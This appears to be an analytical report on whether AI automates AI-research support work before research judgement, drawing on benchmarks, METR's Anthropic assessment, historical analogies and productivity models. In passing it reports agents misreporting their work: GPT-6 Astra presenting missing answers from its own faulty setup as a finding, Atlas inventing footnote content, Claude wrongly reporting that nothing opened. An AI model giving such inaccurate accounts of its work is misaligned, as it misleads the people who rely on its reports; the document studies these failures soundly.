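If AI can recognise weak research before it can produce strong research, companies could use its reviews as a training reward, and its research judgement might improve quickly. These two papers can't establish that AI can recognise weak research, since a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right both times.

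The result has several limitations. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agent software may also have limited the model, so the team repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. It used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes, though it found a dataset with real changes. Neither model was among the best by December 2026.

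Research by AI systems looks stronger when judged by blind peer review. In 2025, the AI system AI Scientist-v2 had three papers under review at a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and publicise only the successes. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance.

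### Tests of smaller research decisions

A whole project can fail for many reasons, so it helps to test single decisions too. The studies of idea choice described earlier asked a model to pick the better of two ideas. In Anthropic's next-step test, the model suggests a step itself. Another Claude model, which is given the outcome of the session, then judges whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

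Claude's rise from 51% to 64% on this test is uncertain because Anthropic used only 129 moments. If the scores came from separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the rise would be about 1 to 25 points. Anthropic tested both models on the same moments, which may make the comparison more precise. A Claude judge may also share Claude's idea of a good next step.

In one task in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, which is closer to what METR's own researchers do. METR staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, staff considered none of them useful, but newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. The bar therefore seems lower than what METR would need to use an evaluation. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

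The most impressive research result comes from an Anthropic experiment on an AI safety problem, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measures how much of the gap a method closes between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could get 80%, a method that reaches 70% closes half the gap.

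Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment. However, their method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. It may suit the test better than the underlying problem, which a researcher with good judgement would want to know before investing so much time in it.

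### The depth of AI contributions to the nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. By March 2026, contributors had cut the time to under 86 seconds. The speedrun is a better test of whether AI can improve on expert work than a new exercise would be, because people have worked on the problem for a long time.

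METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then let several models try to improve the March record and calculated what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget above which people would achieve more than the agent for the same money. Suppose an agent reaches a 1% improvement for $1,000, 1.2% for $3,000 and 1.4% for $10,000. A person would reach about 1.2% for $3,000 and about 4% for $10,000, so the horizon is $3,000.

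GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final versions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The models' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

METR explains the pattern by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. Agents pick the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the higher ones. Running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the first run has already picked the low apples. A company could therefore make quick, useful progress with each new model and still depend on people for the harder improvements.

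These July estimates are already old. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check, mainly because of its strong results on a version of the speedrun with a limited budget. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

The kind of improvement matters as well as the size. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let agents work on the contest without human help to reach the standard in the fewest training steps. The changes that worked were refinements to the optimizer, the part of the training code that adjusts the model after each step, such as limiting the size of each adjustment or keeping the adjustments large for longer. Human contributors to the speedrun invented an optimizer, Muon, which developers now use widely. But human contributors mostly make small improvements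 too, and a few agent runs can't show whether agents would ever produce an invention comparable to Muon.

### What the gap between the two kinds of test measures

The research tests are mostly harder than the engineering tests and also harder to check, so the gap alone does not show how far research judgement trails engineering. The table separates difficulty from ease of checking.

| | A program can check success | A person or another model has to judge it |
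|---|---|---|
| Takes a person hours or less | SWE-bench and CORE-Bench: close to full marks | Anthropic's next-step test: 64% at difficult moments, about 20% where the researcher had chosen well |
| Takes a person a week or more | Anthropic's safety problem: 97%, against 23% for two people. InnovationEval: 15% of the human method's gain | Two unpublished papers: both rejected |

InnovationEval belongs in the left-hand column because a program can measure how well a trained model performs. Agents still did badly on it, so difficulty in checking the final result can't explain the whole gap. On the safety problem, which was just as easy to score, agents did far better than people. One likely reason for the difference is how much work people had already done on each problem. Agents on the safety problem were competing with two researchers who had a week, while in InnovationEval they had to improve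 on a strong existing method and match a published one.

A mathematical problem can also be very hard to solve and still have a solution that is easy to check, since a computer can verify a formal proof.

There is separate evidence that the way work is checked matters. METR has scored the same agents' work both with automatic tests and by judging it as a whole, and the agents did substantially worse when judged as a whole. The tasks were equally hard both times, so difficulty can't explain the drop. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) likewise found much lower performance on "messier", less structured tasks. Agents at OpenAI also do worse on the work that employees give them than on METR's original tasks.

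This weakness also appears outside research. Code can pass every test and still be too untidy for a maintainer to accept. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on ordinary work tasks. A low score on a research test may therefore partly reflect a general difficulty with work that has no clear pass mark, including some support work.

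What to expect next depends on which explanation is right. If AI does worse on research tests mainly because they are harder, its scores should eventually rise as the length of tasks it can complete keeps growing. If the main obstacle is that research takes a lot of effort to score, companies will need new training methods, and engineering scores could keep rising for years without much change in research.

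In a better experiment, evaluators could give all agents the same research question but give only some of them a program that scores their progress. The same experts would then grade all the papers. If the agents with the program did much better, the lack of a score would be a large part of the reason the others did poorly. If both groups failed, the cause would probably be the difficulty of the question.

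Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, also question whether AI progress depends on open-ended research at all. They expect rapid gains in efficiency, which is easy to measure, but don't think these gains will lead to broad self-improvement. If Anthropic's Jack Clark is right that most progress needs little original judgement, a rejected conference paper is weak evidence of how close a company is to automating the research it needs.

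### Why the lag can't be estimated yet

To estimate the lag, a forecaster has to choose one milestone for engineering and another for research. If the engineering milestone is December 2025, when CORE-Bench was solved, the estimate depends almost entirely on which research milestone the forecaster chooses.

| Research milestone | When AI reached it | Lag after CORE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-written paper scores above a workshop's acceptance threshold | Earlier in 2025 | Negative |
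| Claude suggests a better next step than the researcher in over half of difficult moments | November 2025 | About zero |
| Agents beat two researchers on a scored safety problem | April 2026 | About four months |
| An agent's paper satisfies the authors who studied the same question | Not by August 2026 | Over eight months |
| An agent matches SDPO | Not by October 2026 | Over ten months |

The last two rows give only a minimum. They also can't be used to extend a trend, because each test has been run only on models from a short period. For example, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and this single result fits fast and slow growth equally well. AI's share would reach 100% in about 11 months if it doubled every four months, but would take almost three years if it doubled once a year.

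Small samples are another problem. Agents that could write an acceptable paper on half of such questions would still be rejected twice in a row a quarter of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result doesn't rule out a success rate as high as 78%. The very low grades make such a high rate implausible, but they can't show how quickly agents are improving.

Repeating the tests on later models is less informative because those models may have learned a published paper in training, as GPT-6 Astra apparently did with SDPO. Evaluators then need a new paper, which may be easier or harder than the last one, so a change in score could come from the paper instead of the model. One solution is to run older models on each new paper too. If last year's model achieves 10% of the new method's gain and this year's achieves 40%, the difference comes from the models, because both worked on the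 same problem and neither had learned the answer in training.

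## Cases where one kind of work was automated without the other

AI benchmarks cover only a few years, too short a period to show how long research can still depend on human judgement after machines take over the support work. Older scientific tools have a longer record. Some automated a large amount of support work while people went on choosing the research for decades, so treating them as a sign of automated research would have raised a false alarm.

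### When machines replaced human computers

A "computer" was once a person who calculated for a living. Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) describes human computers working with mathematical tables, slide rules and calculating machines. This was support work, because scientists and engineers decided what to calculate. It also had low status. According to the article, employers welcomed women partly because men with elite educations mostly stayed away from the work.

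Nearly 200 women did ballistics calculations for one American project during the Second World War. According to *When Computers Were Women*, six of them went on to program ENIAC, the electronic machine that would replace them. *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) notes that ENIAC was about 1,000 times faster than its predecessors and that computing speeds rose about 100,000-fold between 1945 and 1970. Yet teams of human computers were common until the 1980s because there weren't enough machines to meet the demand. In the late 1940s, the computing pioneer Howard Aiken had thought one or two machines would be enough for all the work there would ever be. Many human computers learned to program, moving from one kind of support work to another.

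Aldighieri and Malpassi studied how computers affected the research itself, using records of 2,200 installations at 184 American universities. Computers were so expensive that universities got their first ones at different times. Within each university, the study compared subjects that had relied heavily on calculation in the early 1940s with subjects that hadn't. After a computer arrived, publications in the calculation-heavy parts of the physical sciences rose by 15% and citations by 22%. In the social sciences, the increases were 10% and 32%. Researchers also moved towards simulation and new methods, although the number of empirical papers kept growing.

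Computers automated the calculations in protein crystallography, but people still had to choose the protein, grow the crystals and interpret the result. Crystallographers pass X-rays through a crystal and measure the resulting pattern. To work out the molecule's shape from that pattern, they have to add together a very large number of waves, which people could do by hand for small molecules but not for proteins. In 1958 John Kendrew used EDSAC, an early British computer, to work out the structure of the protein myoglobin. This was the first three-dimensional protein structure, and Kendrew shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1962. Crystallographers now had many more molecules to choose from, so their choices arguably mattered more than before.

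Machines were taking over arithmetic by 1946, but they did not start choosing research questions for more than 70 years, so the first change was not a sign that the second would soon follow.

### What researchers did after Kinect

A more recent case allows a cleaner comparison. In *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, Furman and Teodoridis (2020) studied Kinect, a motion-sensing camera that Microsoft launched in November 2010 for its Xbox games console. Within a week, a computer science student had released software that let other devices read the camera's data.

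Before Kinect, researchers tracking movement in three dimensions had to write their own programs to estimate depth, clean up the images and fill in missing parts. They usually had to adapt these programs to the place where they worked. Kinect did most of this automatically, so even a novice could use its output. However, it worked poorly in bright sunlight and couldn't interpret everything happening in a scene.

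Neither Microsoft nor the researchers had expected this use of Kinect, so it is unlikely that some earlier change in the field explains both its arrival and what researchers did next. Furman and Teodoridis used papers from a large engineering database to compare the four years before the launch with the four years after. They matched each affected researcher with others who had similar output, numbers of co-authors and ranges of topics before 2011.

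| Group | Papers per year, 2007–2010 | Papers per year, 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers already working on motion sensing | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Their matched comparison group | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| Researchers who entered motion sensing after Kinect | 1.07 | 1.68 |
| Their matched comparison group | 1.09 | 1.02 |

After statistical adjustments, the existing specialists published about 9% more than expected and the newcomers 65% more. The gains were at least as large when Furman and Teodoridis weighted papers by citations, so researchers weren't simply publishing more weak papers.

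Researchers also changed what they studied. One said the field had moved from capturing shape and motion to using that information in robots and AI. A specialist adapted computer vision methods to diagnose malaria and identify tumours. A newcomer who had studied sound waves began combining audio and video to detect seizures in infants. The specialists who broadened their work the most were those who had concentrated most on motion sensing before Kinect.

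The 65% figure probably overstates the effect of automation. Researchers counted as newcomers only if they published on motion sensing after the launch, so all of them had at least one paper in the later period. Productive researchers also have more chances to enter a new area. Some newcomers may have come for the low price, since Kinect cost $150 and earlier 3D cameras cost between $10,000 and $20,000. The main comparison also leaves out people who stopped publishing after 2010, so it can't show whether Kinect pushed some specialists out of research.

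### What the older tools lacked

The Kinect camera could measure arm movements, but researchers still had to design the experiments that used those measurements, and a better camera wouldn't have changed that. Similarly, ENIAC made arithmetic faster, but people still had to choose what to calculate.

A coding agent runs on a general model that can write the code for an experiment, interpret the result and propose the next one. Training that improves one of these abilities may improve the others, and Claude got better at choosing the next research step while its engineering improved. Companies can also train later models on the records of agents' experiments, whereas the papers that used Kinect couldn't be used to train it.

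The older cases are a good guide to narrow tools, such as a program that only restarts failed training jobs. A company could automate all its support work with such programs and be no closer to automating research judgement. For general models, history supports the prediction that support work will be automated first, but gives little reason to expect another gap of decades before research judgement is automated too.

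### Mathematics before office work

In late 2026, AI did some very difficult intellectual work while still failing at ordinary office tasks. It proved major open conjectures in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

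In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* how well AI did the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own designers and web developers. They gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

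The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, short of the 100% Epoch AI would need before handing over a task. If an AI meets 13 of a report's 20 requirements, someone must find and fix the other seven, which could take longer than writing the report from scratch. When Hong repeated the test in November with newer models, none met the standard.

The average also makes AI look further behind than it is, as any test does if it drops tasks once AI can do them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If they had kept it as a twelfth task with a score of 100%, the average would have been about 68%.

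Freelance work shows a similar gap. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video editing, at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. This is fast progress, but the agent still failed on most projects.

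A single model can also be weaker at software engineering than at other work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall on a benchmark of 11 valuable fields, including AI self-improvement. But in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) judged it bad at software engineering.

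### Copying an article between two websites

An earlier test at Epoch AI failed in a stranger way. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three tasks to AI in February 2026. One was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. Ho usually needed about two hours for this and considered most of it tedious.

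Claude, working through a browser extension, opened the file menu and then reported that nothing had opened. It couldn't copy the whole text at once, so it copied one block at a time. When Ho restarted the task, Claude began reading the article one screenshot at a time. Ho gave up on Claude and tried OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, which copied the main text but left out some of the footnotes, made up the content of the rest and didn't use Substack's footnote feature. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

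Such failures are an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for AI, and vice versa. METR's time horizons for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than its main figures, but were growing at about the same rate of two doublings a year. At that rate, AI would reach a given horizon in screen-based support work about three years after reaching it in software, which could easily be later than its first important contributions to research judgement.

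Ho thought there was an even chance that an agent could do the whole copying task by mid-2028. Agents have improved since then. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra and an update to its agent software made browser tasks 1.9 times faster than with GPT-5.6 Sol. However, speed was only one of the problems in February, and a faster agent is no more useful if it still invents footnotes.

### Why some support work may come last

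Some support work is physical, such as replacing a faulty chip. Even generous definitions of general AI exclude it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, but only for intellectual tasks on a computer.

The need for physical work may also do little to slow research. If a cluster loses five chips a day and has 500 spares, software can move jobs to the spares for 100 days before a technician has to replace any chips. A company could automate its research completely and still employ technicians, so their continued employment is no evidence that automated research is far away.

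Other tasks need permission and someone who will take responsibility. Atlas was able to press the publish button, but it might have done so at the wrong moment. Similar mistakes are much more expensive at an AI company. An agent that deletes old copies of models to free storage might save an engineer $300 of work each time. But if one deletion in 10,000 destroys a copy that costs $5 million to recreate, the average loss is $500 per deletion. The company would be right to keep a person in charge, unless that person made the same mistake almost as often. A company can also keep human approval for legal or security reasons long after the agent has become more reliable than its staff.

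Support staff also know things about their employer's systems that nobody has written down. Ho knew that Substack couldn't display tables and that people usually pasted in a screenshot from Epoch AI's website instead. An infrastructure operator might know that one group of machines fails whenever a particular job starts on it. Employees learn such facts over months, whereas each model in Epoch AI's October test had a single attempt.

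Money also affects which work is automated first. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, compared with around 350,000 writing jobs at about $70,000. Total wages are therefore roughly nine times larger for software engineering. The market for an agent that can run one company's unusual cluster is smaller than the market for automating either job, although an AI company might build one for its own use.

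### How far mathematics carries over to AI research

The conjectures are weaker evidence against the predicted order than they first appear, because the comparison is between research in one field and office work in another. Within mathematics, machines took over calculation decades before AI proved famous conjectures, which fits the warning-sign claim. So do Epoch AI's tests, in which models did best on coding and data analysis and worst on open-ended work such as designing informative experiments and interpreting results.

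Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. A failed attempt at a formal proof uses little more than the computing needed to write and check it. In AI research, an AI that needs 1,000 attempts to find a good idea would use over 400,000 GPU-hours if each attempt took as much computing as the average reinforcement learning experiment by Wang and colleagues.

People had also already chosen the goal. By 2026, mathematicians had spent more than 160 years establishing that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving. AI research has some lasting goals too, such as making training cheaper, but a clear goal isn't enough. Owen and Bye found that agents given a clear goal in InnovationEval achieved at most 15% of the gain from a method that people had invented.

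Still, to prove a famous conjecture, a model has to choose which approaches to pursue and which to abandon, not just follow instructions, and mathematicians had failed to find an approach that worked. AI can evidently make such choices well when mistakes waste little time or money. This ability should carry over to parts of AI research where results are similarly easy to check, such as finding a faster algorithm that provably gives the same answer, but much less to choosing the data for a very large training run, which a company may be able to try only once. Better methods for predicting experimental results would narrow the difference.

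The example of mathematics therefore makes it more plausible that automation of support roles would fail to give early warning. AI could begin to do important parts of AI research while people still did support work such as replacing chips, approving deletions and correcting footnotes.

### Which support tasks are informative

A support task is informative about research judgement if doing it well takes some of the same skill. In Epoch AI's October test, for example, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Setting the limit was support work, but recognising that the missing answers came from a faulty setup is part of interpreting any experiment.

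| Support task | What mainly determines when AI takes it over | Evidence about research judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations, routine charts and code that has thorough tests | How easily a computer can check the result | Weak, because AI can succeed without understanding the experiment |
| Replacing failed hardware | Progress in robotics | Almost none |
| Publishing, deleting data and granting access | Company policy and the cost of rare mistakes | Almost none |
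| Running one company's undocumented systems | Whether AI can learn from experience on the job | Moderate, because researchers also rely on such experience |
| Finding out why an experiment gave a strange result | Whether AI can tell a real effect from a fault | Strong |
| Turning a vague request into a sound pilot experiment | Whether AI can see what would make the result misleading | Strong |

Task ratings and usage logs usually combine several of these rows. For example, OpenAI's category for monitoring training runs could include both restarting a crashed job and noticing that an apparently successful run used the wrong training data. Only automation of the second task would be much of a warning sign for automated AI research.

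A company could measure the more informative kind of support work by planting faults in some of its experiments. Suppose it gives an agent 100 experiments, 20 of which contain a fault that produces an interesting but false result. An agent that runs all 100 without help but reports 15 of the false results as discoveries has automated the support work and still lacks the judgement to use it. If later models caught nearly all the faults without being told to look, and raised few false alarms on the other 80 experiments, that would be better evidence that automated research is approaching than another increase in how much code they write.

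## How automated support work changes the pace of AI progress

AI can speed up its own development before it takes over research judgement. When an agent builds a dataset in an hour instead of a day, the researcher can start the next experiment sooner, even if people still choose every research question. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and criticised the company's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI did all of it.

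How much progress speeds up depends on how many hours support work used to take and on what else the research has to wait for.

### What faster support work can do on its own

Amdahl's law puts a number on how far the remaining human work limits the gain:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of human work, 70 on support and 30 on research judgement. If AI makes the support work ten times faster, that work takes seven hours and the whole project takes 37. The labour uplift, or the factor by which human work falls, is then 100/37, or about 2.7. Even if support work took no time at all, the project would still take 30 hours, so the uplift cannot exceed 100/30, or about 3.3.

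Once support work is ten times faster, speeding it up further can save at most seven hours. If AI instead helped people make their decisions in half the time, it would save 15 hours and raise the uplift to about 4.5. It could do this by summarising results or pointing out objections, while people still made every decision.

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but when support work becomes faster, they can do more of it and rely less on judgement. For instance, they can test four versions of an idea instead of working out which is best. Economists often model this with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power that reflects its importance and multiplies the results. With powers of 0.7 for support work and 0.3 for judgement, a tenfold speed-up in support work gives an uplift of 10^0.7, or about 5, so the Amdahl's law figure of 2.7 is cautious.

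### Waiting for compute

Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research output is the square root of the product of labour and compute. Multiplying labour by 2.7 without adding compute then makes research about 1.6 times faster. If support work were instant, research would still be only about 1.8 times faster.

The equal weights are a guess. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, but finds anything from 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute to the reverse somewhat plausible. Across that range, the same uplift of 2.7 makes research between 1.35 and 2 times faster.

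The formula also assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of compute. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, the gain is smaller and has a ceiling. One common version replaces the square root with 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute). An uplift of 2.7 then gives a speed-up of about 1.5, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. In the extreme case there is no gain, so a team whose cluster can run 20 experiments a week still gets 20 results, even if it can now prepare 54.

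Researchers can save compute by testing ideas on smaller models or stopping bad runs early, but this takes judgement. The best AI Researcher in *TasteVal* cut computing time by roughly half. If a company did the same across its research, the effect would be like doubling its experiment compute. With a labour uplift of 2.7, research would become about 2.3 times faster instead of 1.6 times.

Faster research directly speeds up only the part of AI progress that comes from better algorithms, which get more capability from the same training compute. Companies also improve their models by using more compute to train them. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. The table applies this split, with equal weights for labour and experiment compute.

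| What AI speeds up | Labour uplift | Speed-up in algorithmic research | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support work, 2 times | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Support work, 10 times | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Support work, which now takes no time | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Support work, 10 times, and judgement, 2 times | 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

On these assumptions, automating support work noticeably speeds up progress but can't double it.

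### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside attempt to measure the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

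METR estimates that the pace of AI progress has roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times faster since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR also calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from another indicator, in a private version of Anthropic's August risk report.

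When METR pooled the models of all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. Suppose its scores seemed to rise by 10 points a year but really rose by 14. If they now rise by 19, the apparent acceleration is 1.9, but the true one is about 1.4. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its figures may be a better guide to real progress.

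Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend.

METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration applies only to the current pace. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

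The public can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR also didn't publish separate figures for each stage of training, which might have shown whether the gain came mainly from support work or from better research decisions.

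### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra worked backwards from METR's estimate to infer the labour uplift it implies. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and read only the public version.

If capabilities improve twice as fast solely because algorithmic progress sped up, algorithmic progress must be more than twice as fast as before. In Greenblatt's split, algorithms contributed two thirds of each year's progress before the speedup and training compute contributed one third. To double the total with compute's contribution unchanged, algorithms must contribute five thirds of the old total, which is 2.5 times their earlier contribution. If algorithms and compute contributed equally before, the factor is 3. Cotra puts the factor at about 2.5 to 3, but uses a range of 2 to 3 because the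 size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Algorithmic progress also depends on compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, labour uplift must be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so a speed-up of two to three times requires a labour uplift of four to nine times.

Cotra suspects that the current figure is higher still, perhaps about ten, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy improvements faster. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about the same rate as before, so AI has to provide increasing uplift to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, but such reports have often been too high.

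A tenfold uplift in this sense helps much more than having ten times as many staff. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world, so that they think, read and talk faster as well as code faster. A team of ten people can't do ten times as much as one person, partly because they have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others.

The answer depends heavily on the weight given to labour and on how much of the acceleration AI caused. The table shows the labour uplift needed for different combinations of the two. It uses Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training compute and leaves out Cotra's adjustment for harder ideas.

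| Acceleration caused by AI | Labour has a weight of 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, if AI caused all of it | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21 |
| 1.8, if AI caused 80% of the gain | 3.1 | 4.8 | 14 |
| 1.5, if AI caused half of the gain | 2.2 | 3.1 | 6.5 |

If support work takes 70% of the hours, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup from faster support work to 3.3 times, so faster support work alone could produce only the three results below that limit. It could reach the bottom of Cotra's range only if support work took at least 75% of the hours. Otherwise, AI must also be speeding up research judgement, or researchers must be replacing some of that judgement with more experiments.

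Greenblatt's own estimates were much lower. In April 2026, when the median respondent to Anthropic's staff poll reported a fourfold gain, Greenblatt's best guess for labour uplift was about 1.55-fold. With the weights given earlier, that implies progress about 1.2 times faster. Greenblatt thought even a true fourfold uplift would make progress only 1.75 times faster, and that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 5.3-fold. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate suggests this was too low, but the guess for April may have been right, since Anthropic's models have improved a great deal since then.

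### Checking the uplift against the volume of code

Anthropic's code output is a separate check on Cotra's inference. In July, Kwa inferred a labour uplift of about 2.8 from the eightfold rise in code per person, though not everyone at METR agrees. Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of researchers' time.

Kwa's estimate of the uplift depends little on how easily code can substitute for other research work, because researchers shift their time when coding gets faster. If code is a poor substitute, they spend the time they save on other work, so total code rises eightfold only if AI has made coding much more than eight times faster. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up produces the same rise.

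This check also rules out a strictly fixed mix of work. If every hour of other research needed as much code as before, code output could at most have doubled. It grew by more than that, so researchers must have changed how they work. Amdahl's law therefore gives a conservative estimate of Anthropic's labour uplift, at least if most of the new code is useful.

The table adds the same calculation for the third quarter, when code per engineer was reportedly over 45 times the 2024 level.

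| How well code substitutes for other work | Coding speed-up implied by 8 times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Labour uplift at 8 times | Labour uplift at 45 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8 | 50% | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Well (elasticity 2) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 | 12 |

At eight times the code, the three estimates are nearly the same. At 45 times, they range from 3.7 to 12, so the newer figure can't narrow Cotra's range.

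Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers Kwa's estimate from 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long as human code for the same job, a rough figure from METR's first trial, the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. But if AI made researchers' other work 1.3 times faster, the original 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

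These estimates for the second quarter mostly fall below Cotra's range for the autumn. Anthropic's models may have improved enough in between to explain the difference, or AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

### More compute as a rival explanation

Some sceptics think extra computing power explains much of the acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have made a large jump because Anthropic trained it with unusually large amounts of compute. If so, progress would slow again as compute returned to its trend. The essay also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks, which is the opposite of one of METR's explanations for the lower pooled estimate.

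METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, and this counts against the first of these explanations. Experiment compute could still have contributed, and it is central to Tadepalli's argument that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

The effects of labour and experiment compute are hard to separate because each input makes the other more useful. Suppose AI raises labour uplift to 2.7 and the company has twice as much experiment compute as its earlier trend would have provided. If the two inputs have equal weights, the acceleration is about 1.9, close to METR's estimate. It would be about 1.4 with AI's help alone and about 1.3 with the extra compute alone.

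AI's share of the gain depends on which input we add first. If we add AI first, it contributes 0.43 of the total gain of 0.88, or just under half. If we add the compute first, AI contributes the remaining 0.61, or about 69%. Part of the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli could therefore be about how to divide a joint effect. The division matters less to someone who only wants to know how fast AI is improving, since the company has both the agents and the chips.

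The combined effect of AI labour and more compute could grow quickly. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while labour uplift reached 3.5, total research input would rise about fivefold, compared with a doubling from AI labour alone.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that even fully automated research would not create a self-sustaining loop of AI progress. In such a loop, each improvement in AI would produce enough further research for another improvement of similar size, without a continual increase in chips and staff. Naam estimates that the current loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This means that each improvement now leads to another roughly a tenth to a fifth as large.

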